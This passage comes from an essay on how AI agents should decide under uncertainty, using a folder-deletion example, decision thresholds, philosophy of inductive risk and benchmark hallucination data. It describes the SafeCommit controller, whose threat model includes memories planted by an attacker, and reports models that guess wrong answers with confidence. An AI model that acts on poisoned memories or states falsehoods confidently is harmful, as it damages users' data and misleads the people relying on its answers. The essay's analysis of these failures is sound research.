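Steele and Stefánsson accept the rule when the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison between the old ones. If a tenant realizes that the landlord might sell the flat, that shouldn't affect how likely the neighbours are to be noisy rather than quiet. In the folder case, the agent should ask whether the accounting program would explain any of the evidence it already has. If the agent suspected a colleague only because a file was opened in January, the program offers another explanation, so keeping the nine-to-one ratio would be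 a mistake.

The rule is also doubtful when an interested party chooses which possibilities to mention, a problem that *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) raises. If a seller warns a buyer about a risk in a rival's product, the buyer should consider why the seller mentioned it before adjusting any probabilities.

### Options that do tolerably in many scenarios

An agent can avoid some of these questions by looking for an option that has an acceptable outcome in every scenario on its list. Suppose it compares deleting the folder, archiving it, and leaving it alone, using the following payoffs.

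| | Nobody uses it | A colleague uses it | A program reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | +10 | −190 | −190 |
| Archive | +8 | −5 | −20 |
| Leave alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the agent can tolerate a loss of at most 25, it can rule out deletion without using any probabilities. It still needs a way to choose between archiving the folder and leaving it alone. With the earlier credences of 0.855, 0.095 and 0.05, archiving has an expected utility of about 5.4, which makes it the better option.

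This approach offers some protection against scenarios that aren't on the list. Archiving works for both the colleague and the program because anyone can restore the files, and it would work for most other users for the same reason. But if the drive erases archived folders after 90 days and the program runs once a year, the files will be gone before anyone notices they are needed.

Listing more possibilities doesn't always improve the agent's choice. If it imagines enough far-fetched scenarios, it can find one in which any given option ends badly, including leaving the folder alone. Some philosophers also argue that unawareness leaves no option better than any other. The agent therefore needs a principled way to decide which scenarios to keep.

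### SafeCommit

*SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) proposes a way to do this for LLM agents that act on stored memories. A controller between the agent's reasoning and its tools releases an action only if the action is safe in every situation that remains plausible.

In their example, a user asks an agent to delete some temporary files and send a note saying the job is done. The agent has stored memories of which directory is disposable and which address to use. Both may be right, but the directory may now hold shared results, or the address may be out of date or planted by an attacker. The controller proceeds as follows.

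1. It lists situations that differ in whether the proposed actions would be safe. An LLM can help to propose them.
2. It removes any situation that contradicts hard evidence, such as one with an impossible date.
3. It scores how badly each remaining situation fits the evidence, considering the age and source of the memories, the latest tool results and the rules the agent works under. It drops those that score above a cut-off.
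4. It merges situations that agree on which actions are safe. The contents of a file don't matter, for instance, if they make no difference to whether the agent may delete it.
5. It releases an action if that action is safe in every situation left.
6. If no action passes, it looks for a cheap check, or probe, that could remove the situations standing in the way. Looking up who owns the directory could settle whether deletion is safe, while asking the user "are you sure?" might not.
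7. If no probe is worth its cost, or the budget runs out, it falls back on deferring, escalating or abstaining.

The cut-off comes from past cases in which the true situation is known. Let α be the share of cases in which the controller may drop the true situation, say 5 percent. With 2,000 past cases, the cut-off is the 1,901st lowest score that a true situation received. If new cases resemble the old ones and the true situation is on the list, the controller will keep it at least 95 percent of the time. This is split conformal prediction, a standard statistical method that doesn't require the scores to be probabilities.

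### The bound and the situation nobody listed

If the true situation is still on the list when the controller acts, the action is safe, because it is safe in everything on the list. An unsafe action therefore requires the true situation to be missing, which can happen in two ways. With probability β, nobody listed it in the first place. With probability 1 − β somebody did, and the controller then dropped it with probability at most α. So

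P(unsafe action) ≤ β + (1 − β)α.

For α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, this gives 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.145. Out of 1,000 decisions, the true situation is never listed in 100, and the controller drops it in up to 45 of the other 900. Better calibration can reduce the 45 but not the 100. The rate of unsafe actions may be below 0.145, because an agent that isn't considering the true situation may still choose a safe action by chance.

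The argument also assumes that the controller correctly judges which actions are safe in each situation, and it covers only one decision. If each of 20 independent decisions carried the full 5 percent risk, the chance of at least one unsafe action would be about 64 percent. Akewar and Ranjan suggest dividing a total risk budget among the decisions.

They tested the controller in a simulator with α set at 5 percent. Each episode had three possible actions and three to six candidate situations, and misleading memories could make a false situation look likely. They ran 4,000 test episodes with each of ten random seeds. All figures below are percentages of episodes.

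| Method | Unsafe action | Task completed | Fell back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the best-fitting situation | 41.2 | 58.8 | 0.0 |
| Fall back if the leading situations score closely | 19.2 | 48.1 | 32.7 |
| Check one situation at random, then act | 4.8 | 95.2 | 0.0 |
| SafeCommit without probes | 2.5 | 44.7 | 52.8 |
| SafeCommit with up to two probes | 2.6 | 97.4 | 0.0 |

A single random check cuts unsafe actions from 41.2 to 4.8 percent, so much of the improvement comes from checking anything at all. Choosing the checks well nearly halves the remaining rate, with an average of only 0.55 checks per episode.

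Without probes, SafeCommit looks just as safe, partly because it acted in only 47.2 percent of episodes. It acted unsafely in 2.5 percent of all episodes, so about 5.3 percent of its actions were unsafe, roughly twice the rate with probes. This doesn't break the 5 percent guarantee, which is measured over all episodes, including those where the controller didn't act. But the 5.3 percent figure is the relevant one for deciding how far to trust an action that the controller has released.

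In all these runs the simulator put the true situation on the list, so β was zero. The 2.6 percent therefore measures how well the controller filters and probes a complete list, but not how often a real agent would leave the true situation off or what would happen if it did. Akewar and Ranjan tested the effect of such omissions separately by removing the true situation from some of the lists. In the table, the upper bound comes from the formula above, and all figures are percentages.

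| True situation never listed | Unsafe action | Upper bound | Fell back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| 2.0 | 3.9 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| 5.0 | 6.2 | 9.8 | 0.0 |
| 10.1 | 10.1 | 14.6 | 0.0 |

The last column is the most worrying because the controller never declined to act, even when the true situation was missing from a tenth of its lists. Its probes could only distinguish among the situations on its list, so once an action was safe in all of those, the controller took that action, though it could be wrong in the true one.

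A real probe might do better by returning a result that fits no situation on the list, which would be a strong sign that something is missing. To benefit from this, the controller would need an extra rule to stop when it has ruled out every situation on the list. Under the current condition for acting, an empty list permits every action, because it contains no situation in which the action is unsafe.

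Adding a catch-all to the list, such as "deletion is unsafe for some reason not listed here", doesn't solve the problem either. It would cover the accounting program and anything else the agent had missed, but no probe could rule it out. The controller would therefore never delete anything unless the entry scored badly enough to be dropped, and an unspecified situation has no source or date to score.

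Someone can review the agent's past decisions and count how often the situation that proved true was missing from its list of possibilities. The count will probably be too low, because people are more likely to investigate omissions that caused visible harm.

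## How sure an agent must be before it acts

After listing the possibilities as well as it can, an agent still needs to know whether its credence is high enough to act on. For the folder on the shared drive, that depends on the payoffs, which are 10 for deleting the folder if it is unused, −190 for deleting it if it is in use, and 0 for leaving it alone.

### The threshold formula

Let *p* be the agent's credence that the folder is unused, *G* the gain from deleting an unused folder, and *L* the loss from deleting one that is in use. The expected utility of deleting is *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*. This is above 0 if *pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*. Adding *pL* to both sides gives *p*(*L* + *G*) > *L*, so the agent should act when

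*p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*).

For the folder, the threshold is 190 / (190 + 10) = 0.95. At the agent's starting credence of 0.90, deleting has an expected utility of 9 − 19 = −10, so it should leave the folder alone. If the log had a 0.8 chance of showing any use, a clean log raises the credence to 0.978 and the expected utility to about 5.7. If the chance was only 0.5, a clean log raises the credence to 0.947, just below the threshold. The chance must be at least about 0.53 for a clean log to justify deleting the folder.

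The threshold depends only on the ratio of the loss to the gain.

| Loss compared with gain | Acceptance threshold |
|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50 |
| 3 times as large | 0.75 |
| 9 times | 0.90 |
| 19 times | 0.95 |
| 99 times | 0.99 |
| 999 times | 0.999 |

The last rows are hard to apply honestly. An agent needs a record of several thousand claims to which it assigned a probability of 0.999 to check whether 999 in 1,000 such claims are true, and few agents have one.

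Gains and losses also depend on what the agent would do otherwise. If leaving the folder alone would make the night's backup fail, a loss of 40, then deleting an unused folder gains 50 and deleting a used one loses 150, so the threshold falls to 0.75. If instead the backup is safe but the agent can archive the folder, which is worth 8 if nobody uses it and −5 if a colleague does, then deleting gains only 2 over archiving and risks losing 185, so the threshold rises to 185/187, or about 0.989. At a credence of 0.978, an agent that compares deleting the folder only with leaving it alone would therefore delete it, even though archiving is better.

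The threshold is also only as accurate as the estimate of the loss. If the folder might hold the only copy of the company's accounts, and its loss is valued at 1,990, the agent needs a credence of 0.995 before it acts.

### Accepting a claim without believing it

An agent that deletes the folder at a credence of 0.978 still has some doubt. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen separated belief from acceptance in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). He defined belief as a disposition to feel that a claim is true, and acceptance as a policy of using the claim as a premise, which people can adopt at will, unlike belief. For the purposes of a trial, a defence lawyer can accept that a client is innocent without believing it.

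Michael Bratman argued in *Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context* (1992) that a person can reasonably accept something when making one decision but not another, even if their belief stays the same. Suppose a man thinks a chair and a tall ladder are equally likely to be in good condition. He sits on the chair without checking it but checks the ladder before he climbs it. The threshold formula explains the difference, because a fall from the ladder would be much worse.

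In another of Bratman's examples, someone planning a building project takes it for granted that the costs will come out at the top of the estimated range, because running out of money halfway would be a serious problem. He would bet on a lower figure, so he is accepting something he thinks is probably false. That is a sensible way to plan, but anyone who later reads the figure as a forecast will be misled.

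The same thing can happen when an agent keeps notes. If it writes "the folder is unused" after deciding that 0.978 was enough for archiving, it may later treat the note as fact and use it to justify deletion. The agent should also record that it accepted the claim only for archiving.

### The lottery paradox

The lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg published in *Probability and the Logic of Rational Belief* (1961), shows why an agent can't set one high threshold and treat everything above it as settled for all purposes.

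Suppose an agent accepts any claim in which its credence is above 0.99, and a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. The agent's credence that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999, so it accepts that claim, and it accepts the same claim about every other ticket. If it may also combine the claims it accepts, it must accept that every ticket will lose, even though it knows that one will win. Raising the threshold to 0.9999 doesn't help, because the same problem arises in a lottery with 100,000 tickets.

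Kyburg responded to the lottery paradox by giving up the rule that an agent may combine whatever it accepts. This is a drawback, since the point of accepting premises is to reason from them together. Cohen kept the rule for acceptance but rejected it for belief. On his view, a person can believe of each ticket that it will lose without being committed to the conclusion that they all will.

The lottery paradox is much less of a problem if an agent accepts a claim only for a particular decision. Suppose you hold one of 1,000 tickets in a lottery with a single $500 prize. You can accept that your ticket will lose when you plan next month's spending, but not when you decide whether to throw the ticket away. If an emptier wallet is worth one cent to you, throwing it away makes sense only if your credence that it will lose is above 500/500.01, or about 0.99998, and your credence is only 0.999.

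Suppose an agent is tidying a shared drive with 100 folders, each unused with probability 0.98 independently of the others. Deleting any one of them has an expected benefit of 9.8 and an expected harm of 3.8, for a net expected utility of 6, so the agent may reasonably delete them all. But the probability that all 100 are unused is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13, and the agent should expect to destroy about two folders that somebody needs. The agent would be wrong to report that all 100 were unused, or to cancel the only backup on that assumption.

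### Who should set the threshold

If the threshold depends on how bad an error would be, somebody has to judge that. In the 1950s this became a dispute about whether scientists can work without making value judgments. Philosophers now discuss it as inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that they can't. His argument runs as follows.

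1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. So a scientist who accepts one must have decided that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how serious a mistake would be, which is partly an ethical question.
5. So scientists make value judgments as part of their job.

Rudner argued that we need more confidence to accept that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of some poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

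Richard Jeffrey rejected the first premise in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He argued that a scientist should report how probable the hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever has to act. He pointed out that one hypothesis can bear on many decisions. A doctor giving a batch of polio vaccine to children needs to be surer that it contains no live virus than someone giving it to animals. The scientist who tested the batch can't pick one threshold that suits both, and may not know who will use the result.

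Rudner had anticipated the objection that scientists can report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.978 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.978, and so must still have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. Jeffrey answered that having a credence is not the same as accepting a further claim about that credence.

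Jeffrey is right about credences, but a reported probability usually depends on assumptions that somebody has accepted. The figure of 0.978 for the folder assumed that the log would show use of an active folder with probability 0.8. If the agent got that 0.8 by finding 16 of 20 known active folders in the log, the true detection rate could easily be 0.6 or 0.9, which would change the figure to 0.957 or 0.989. The agent could average over all the possible rates, but it would still be assuming that the 20 folders were typical and that the log was working. At some point it has to stop checking such assumptions, and when it may stop depends on what is at stake.

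Katie Steele revived Rudner's conclusion in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2012). An adviser's beliefs are often messier than the form in which she has to report them. She may have to choose from a few standard phrases, such as "likely" and "very likely", when her view falls between two of them. She then has to weigh the risk of overstating the probability against the risk of understating it.

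Gregor Betz replied in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013) that scientists can hedge their claims so that they don't have to weigh the consequences of being wrong. Instead of asserting an uncertain hypothesis, they can give a range, say what the evidence does not rule out, or make the claim conditional on an assumption. With enough hedging, the statement becomes as safe to assert as the everyday facts that everyone relies on whatever the stakes.

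But a statement can be very likely true and still too vague to be useful. An agent that reports a probability between 0.80 and 0.999 that the folder is unused will almost certainly be right, but its user can't tell whether the probability is above 0.95. A narrower range would be more useful but wrong more often. Someone must decide how much risk of error to accept for a usable answer, and that again depends on the stakes. Betz has shown that scientists can keep values out of judging whether a hedged claim is true, but not that they can keep values out of choosing which hedged claim to make.

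Jeffrey's division of labour is still good advice for an agent that only reports, because its reader knows more about the consequences. It fails when the agent itself deletes the folder, because no one else is left to apply a threshold. The agent can partly restore the division by asking the user, "How bad would it be if someone still needed this?" This is a better question than "Are you sure?" because the user may know the answer.

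A single system can also contain a similar division. Pareschi (2026), in *A Minimal κ–τ Logic for Risk-Sensitive Abduction*, describes a logic in which neural networks estimate how plausible each explanation is, while people set the score an explanation must reach before the system commits to it. Explanations that score below this threshold but above a lower floor remain under consideration. For example, a patient might have either of two conditions, with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, and the treatment for each is harmful if the patient has the other. The system would keep both diagnoses open and wait for a test.

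Expected utility already gives this result, as Pareschi grants. If the right treatment has a utility of 10 and the wrong one −100, the threshold is about 0.91, so a probability of 0.55 would not justify treatment. The logic adds a threshold that people can see, set and audit. In its minimal form, though, it applies the same threshold to every hypothesis in a given model, so it can't yet set different thresholds for a chair and a ladder. Pareschi leaves that for later work.

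### Thresholds in tests of language models

A test's scoring can set how confident a model should be before it answers. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess can therefore raise the score but never lower it, so the confidence threshold is zero and the model should always answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai of OpenAI and three colleagues partly blame this scoring for hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that models state with confidence. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers simply as right or wrong. The tenth uses a ten-point scale, but may still give "I don't know" a lower mark than an answer with made-up facts.

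They propose that each question announce a confidence target, *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's credence in its answer is *p*, the expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Multiplying by 1 − *t*, which is positive, gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* − *t*. So answering beats "I don't know" only if *p* is greater than *t*. The folder formula derived the threshold from the gain and loss, whereas the examiner picks a threshold and works out the loss that would justify it. A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, 0.75 needs 3 (the paper misprints this as 2), and 0.9 needs 9. A threshold of 0.95 needs 19, the same ratio as for the folder.

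If a model guesses on 100 questions with a 10 percent chance of being right on each, it gains 10 points on average under ordinary marking. With a target of 0.75, each wrong answer loses 3 points, so on average the model would gain 10 points and lose 270.

Exams for people have long penalized wrong answers, including earlier versions of the American SAT and several Indian entrance exams. The proposal is unusual because it states the confidence target in the question and is meant for mainstream tests rather than separate tests of hallucination. With a stated target, a single model can do best at every target by answering exactly when its credence is high enough, whereas with a hidden penalty, a model that answers less often will do best under some penalties and one that answers more often under others. An examiner can check whether a model adjusts to the target by asking the same questions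 with different targets and comparing the error rates.

Telling a model in words to answer only if it knows doesn't seem to stop it from guessing. Kalai and his colleagues gave that instruction to DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, and asked it for Kalai's birthday. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

One acknowledged limit of the proposal is that its targets are somewhat arbitrary. Ideally the penalty would match the harm a wrong answer would do, but that harm differs between users and uses. A model that does well on such a test can follow a threshold it has been given, but it may still be bad at working out that deleting a folder calls for a threshold of 0.95 and suggesting a restaurant calls for a lower one.

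Training can reward guessing in the same way as tests. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a method in which the model gives a confidence score with each answer and earns a reward for both correctness and calibration. Rewarding correctness matters because a model could be perfectly calibrated by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. Suppose the model gets 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and in either case loses the square of the gap between its stated confidence and that score. If its answer is right with probability *p* and it states *p*, its expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), which equals *p*². This rises with *p*, so the model does best with the answer most likely to be right, while a deliberately wrong answer earns 0.

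### How often models guess

In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Jackson, Keating and colleagues at the AI benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis introduced a test that penalizes wrong answers. The questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, and have short, exact answers, like a date or a number. The models can't search for the answers. The prompt instructs them to answer only if they are confident and states that it is better to abstain than to be wrong.

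The main score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, as a percentage of all questions. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds, so the implied confidence threshold for answering is 0.5, though the instructions, as Jackson and colleagues describe them, don't state one. In the first round, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and a model that refused every question would have come fourth. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis, and is harder because the firm has removed questions that most models could answer. Even so, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67.

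Artificial Analysis separately reports a hallucination rate, which measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. It is the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not get right, including those it answered partly right or refused to answer. The latest figures come from the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and its results page for *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Effort is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.

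| Model | Effort | Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Maximum | about 57% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |

The figure for Fable is calculated from two rounded results. Fable got 79 percent of the questions right, and its score of 67 means that it answered about 12 percent wrongly, out of the 21 percent it didn't get right.

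The hallucination rate measures how cautious a model is, and the right amount of caution depends on the stakes. The rates in this table therefore can't show that the Gemini models judge their own knowledge well and the others badly. A perfectly calibrated model with a credence of exactly 0.6 in its answer to each of 100 questions should answer them all if the threshold is 0.5. It will get 60 right and 40 wrong, for a score of 20, and its hallucination rate will be 100 percent because it never declined. If it had refused every question, its rate and score would both have been zero.

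Someone deciding whether to rely on an answer needs to know instead what share of the model's answers are right. Fable got 79 of its 91 answers right, or about 87 percent. That is impressive on questions this hard, but it wouldn't be high enough for an agent to act in the folder case.

Guessing rates have been changing quickly in both directions. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate on the older version of the test had fallen from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis also found that month that Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5 (67.2 percent against 65.4) but guessed more (72.6 percent against 63.6). The extra right and wrong answers cancelled out, so the two models had the same score.

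The way the firm combines its results can also shift the threshold unintentionally. Since October 2026, its overall index of model ability has given accuracy a weight of 10 percent and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5 percent (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If a model with 79 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 9 refusals correctly answered one of the questions it had refused, its accuracy would rise by 1 point, adding 0.10 to the index. But its hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 to 12/20, or from 57.1 to 60 percent, subtracting 0.14, so the correct answer would lower its overall score by about 0.04. The model would still gain by turning a wrong answer into a right one, so the index does reward knowledge, but it sets no sensible threshold for when a model like this should answer.

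### The same probability from different evidence

So far the agent's decision has depended only on a credence and a threshold, but two equal credences can rest on very different amounts of evidence. Suppose the agent is deciding whether to delete a folder of old invoices and a folder of old photos. People have checked 5,000 similar invoice folders and found 4,800 unused. They have checked only 25 similar photo folders and found 24 unused. The unused share is 0.96 in both cases. If the agent adopts that share as its credence that each folder is unused, both credences are just above the threshold of 0.95, and deleting either folder has an expected utility of 9.6 − 7.6 = 2.

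John Maynard Keynes called the difference between such cases the weight of evidence in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). Relevant new evidence can make a claim more or less probable, but it always adds weight, because the probability then rests on more evidence.

| | Invoice folder | Photo folder |
|---|---|---|
| Past checks | 5,000 | 25 |
| Share that were unused | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 95% confidence interval for the true share | 0.954 to 0.965 | 0.80 to 0.999 |
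| Share after one more check finds a folder in use | 0.960 | 0.923 |

The whole interval for the invoices is above the threshold, and one more result would hardly change the share. But the interval for the photos extends far below the threshold, and a single bad result would reverse the decision.

### Higher stakes and firmer probabilities

Keynes was unsure how the weight of evidence should affect a choice. In *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, the economist Hill (2016) proposes that the more there is at stake, the more confident an agent must be in the probabilities it uses.

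His main example is an urn with an unknown mixture of black and white balls. Someone has watched 15 draws, with the ball put back each time, and nine were black. She can bet on the next ball at either of two levels, or not at all.

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Small bet | +$15 | −$10 |
| Large bet | +$1.5 million | −$1 million |
| No bet | 0 | 0 |

Hill assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to the agent, so losing a million is no worse for her than the arithmetic implies. The threshold formula then gives 0.4 for both bets, since 10/25 and 1/2.5 are equal. If her credence in black is 0.6, the formula implies that she should take either bet. But Hill thinks the agent could reasonably take the small bet and have no settled view about the large one.

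He supports this with a standard statistical test. If only 40 percent of the balls were black, nine or more black balls would turn up in 15 draws about 9.5 percent of the time. That is unusual enough to reject the 40 percent hypothesis at the lenient 10 percent level, but not at the more common 5 percent level. A stricter standard seems reasonable when a million dollars is at stake.

In Hill's theory, the agent uses a range of probabilities that widens as the stakes rise. She prefers one option to another only if it is better throughout the range. If the range for the small bet is 0.5 to 0.7, all of it is above the break-even probability of 0.4, so she takes the bet. If the range for the large bet is 0.35 to 0.8, her expected result is a loss of $125,000 at one end and a gain of $1 million at the other, so she has no settled preference.

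We can use the confidence intervals for the two folders as such ranges. Deleting the invoices has a positive expected utility throughout their interval. Deleting the photos has an expected utility between −30 and about +9.8, so the interval doesn't settle whether to delete them. Archiving the photos has an expected utility of 5.4 even at the bottom of the interval, which is another reason to prefer a step that people can reverse.

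Hill describes two ways for an agent to choose when it must act without a settled preference. It can use only the beliefs it is confident enough in for the stakes involved, like a government that bases its climate policy on scientific certainties alone. Or it can go on its best guess, like an entrepreneur who trusts a gut feeling. In the photo example, an agent that goes by the worst case in the interval will leave the photos alone, and one that goes by its best guess of 0.96 will delete them. Hill gives conditions that characterize each approach but doesn't say that either is right in general. An agent acting for someone else has a reason to prefer the first approach, because it may have to justify the deletion to that person.

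The theory doesn't specify how to measure the stakes. They might depend on the worst possible outcome, the best, or the largest difference the choice could make. The measure matters when a large risk is divided into small ones. Suppose the woman at the urn already holds a bet and can repeatedly enlarge it by another $15 against $10. If the stakes are the difference each choice makes, they are always low, and she accepts every time. After 100,000 steps she holds the large bet, which she had no settled preference for when it was a single choice. If the stakes are the worst possible outcome, they rise with every step, and at some point she stops.

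Hill accepts, in setting out the theory, that preferences can fail to add up across such a series. But for an agent that deletes files one at a time, the way stakes are defined matters in practice. Each of 100,000 deletions may be minor on its own, so the agent should measure the stakes by everything it will have deleted by the end.

### Does weight matter in itself?

Many defenders of expected utility think the weight of evidence matters only because it affects how much the agent could gain from more evidence. One more check could easily change the decision about the photos, so it may be worth making, whereas a check on the invoices would almost certainly change nothing. But if the agent can't learn anything more and must choose now, they argue, it should treat two folders alike when they have the same credence and the same payoffs.

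Spreading out the possible probabilities doesn't change the expected utility of acting, as long as their average stays the same. Suppose the true share of unused photo folders is either 0.92 or 1.00, and the agent thinks these equally likely. Deleting a folder has an expected utility of −6 in the first case and 10 in the second. The average is 2, the same as if the share were known to be 0.96.

They can also deny that the two credences were equal. An agent that starts out thinking every possible share of unused folders equally likely, and then sees that 24 out of 25 are unused, should have a credence of 25/27, or about 0.926. For the invoices, the same method gives 0.960. The photo folder then falls below the 0.95 threshold, so the agent can leave it alone without needing a theory of weight. Some of the worry about thin evidence therefore comes from using the proportion in a small sample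 as the credence.

This is a good reply when the agent has a sensible starting point and has thought of the relevant possibilities. It is weaker in an open world, where the agent may have missed something important, which would make its average wrong too. Five thousand past checks offer some protection, and much more than twenty-five would, because most common surprises would have turned up by now.

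Even if the objection is right, an agent has a reason to report the weight of its evidence along with the probability. If it reports only a probability of 0.96 for each folder, the user can't tell that it might be worth looking inside the one with the photos.

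## When more evidence is worth waiting for

An agent with little evidence can often get more by reading a log, asking a colleague or waiting a week. Each of these takes time or somebody's attention, so the agent needs to know what it would gain. The value of information is how much an agent can expect a piece of evidence to improve its decision, before accounting for what it takes to get that evidence.

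### What an answer is worth

Suppose the agent can only delete the folder on the shared drive or leave it alone. If its credence that nobody uses the folder is 0.90, deleting has an expected utility of −10, so the agent would leave the folder alone, which has an expected utility of 0.

Suppose the folder has an owner who knows whether anyone uses it. With probability 0.90, the owner will say that nobody does, and the agent will delete the folder and gain 10. With probability 0.10, the owner will say that somebody does, and the agent will leave the folder alone and gain 0. Deciding after the answer is worth 0.90 × 10 + 0.10 × 0 = 9. Deciding without it is worth 0, so the answer is worth 9.

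The access log is worth less because it misses a fifth of the folders in use. The probability that it will show no use is 0.92, which is 0.90 for an unused folder plus 0.02 for a folder whose use the log missed. If it shows no use, the agent's credence that the folder is unused will pass the 0.95 threshold and the agent will delete it; otherwise the agent will leave the folder alone. Checking the log is therefore worth 0.90 × 10 − 0.02 × 190 = 5.2.

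If a question subtracts 2 for the owner's time and reading the log subtracts nothing, asking straight away is worth 9 − 2 = 7. Reading the log first and asking only if it is clean is worth 9 − 0.92 × 2 = 7.16, because the log makes the question unnecessary in 8 percent of cases.

Evidence isn't worth waiting for if it could change the agent's credence but not its decision. For example, if a log catches only half of the folders in use, even a clean result would leave the agent's credence just below the threshold for acting.

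The owner's answer is worth most when the agent's credence is at the threshold.

| Credence that the folder is unused | Best choice without asking | Value of the owner's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Leave | 5.0 |
| 0.90 | Leave | 9.0 |
| 0.95 | Either | 9.5 |
| 0.98 | Delete | 3.8 |
| 0.999 | Delete | 0.19 |

An agent with a credence of 0.50 has less to gain from asking about the folder than one with a credence of 0.95, even though it is much less sure. The agent at 0.50 would leave the folder alone if it didn't ask, and half the time the owner would only confirm that choice.

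### How a reversible step changes the sum

Suppose the agent can also quarantine the folder, which moves it to another disk for 30 days and then deletes it unless somebody asks for it back. Quarantine is worth 9 if nobody uses the folder, slightly less than deleting it at once, and −5 if somebody does, because they have to stop and get it restored. Its expected utility is 0.90 × 9 − 0.10 × 5 = 7.6.

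If the owner answers, the agent still does best by deleting an unused folder and leaving a used one alone, which is worth 9. But it can now get 7.6 by quarantining the folder without asking, so the answer adds only 1.4. If asking lowers the payoff by 2, the agent should quarantine the folder instead.

The log also loses most of its value. If the log were clean, the agent would quarantine the folder rather than delete it, and if the log showed use, the agent would leave the folder alone. That plan is worth 0.90 × 9 − 0.02 × 5 = 8.0, 0.4 more than quarantining without checking the log.

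Reversible steps usually make waiting less valuable, because they limit the harm that the missing evidence would have prevented, but sometimes they make it more valuable. The log that catches only half of the folders in use was worth nothing when the agent could only delete the folder or leave it alone. It is worth 0.25 if the agent can also quarantine the folder, because the agent would then do so unless the log showed use.

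The −5 applies only if anyone who needs the folder will notice within 30 days. Suppose there is an even chance that they won't, as with a program that runs only a few times a year. Quarantine is then worth 8.1 − 0.05 × 5 − 0.05 × 190 = −1.65. The agent would do better to leave the folder alone, and the owner's answer is again worth 9.

### Good's theorem

None of these values was negative. The statistician I. J. Good proved in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) that if evidence is free, an agent that maximizes expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at it before choosing.

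The table below shows why in the log example. Each figure is a utility multiplied by its probability, so each row adds up to that option's expected utility.

| | Log is clean | Log shows use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 5.2 | −15.2 | −10.0 |
| Quarantine | 8.0 | −0.4 | 7.6 |
| Leave alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that doesn't look has to pick one row, and the best row totals 7.6. An agent that looks can pick the best figure in each column, which gives 8.0 + 0 = 8.0. This total can't be lower than the best row's, because the agent could pick that row in both columns. The same reasoning works for any number of options and results. Bradley and Steele (2016) say in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the average of the maximums is at least as high as the maximum average. The two are equal only if one option is best whatever the evidence turns out to be.

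Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier. Suppose a horse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey is riding it, and another given everything known about the race. Both can be correct relative to their evidence, so why should a bettor prefer the second? Keynes had found a similar question about the weight of evidence "highly perplexing". *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces earlier answers to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics*. All these answers are that the bettor can expect to choose better with more evidence.

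That is only an expectation. Suppose the agent can only delete or leave a folder, and it reads the logs of 1,000 folders like this one. It will delete the 920 with clean logs. This gains 9,000 from the 900 that nobody uses and loses 3,800 on the 20 that are in use. Without the logs, it would have left all 1,000 in place. Reading them therefore gains 5,200 overall, but it leaves the people who use those 20 folders worse off.

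The agent doesn't need to know what it might observe. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* shows that the theorem holds even for someone who is just going to think about a problem and hope for an idea, as long as they regard the coming change in their beliefs as genuine learning. That condition implies that their present credence equals the average of the credences they might end up with. The theorem is therefore useful in an open world, where nobody can list every result in advance. However, Skyrms's proof keeps the list of states fixed, so it doesn't cover evidence that reveals a possibility the agent had never considered.

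### When free evidence can be bad

Good's own condition was that the cost should be negligible, and few checks cost nothing. There are also less obvious exceptions.

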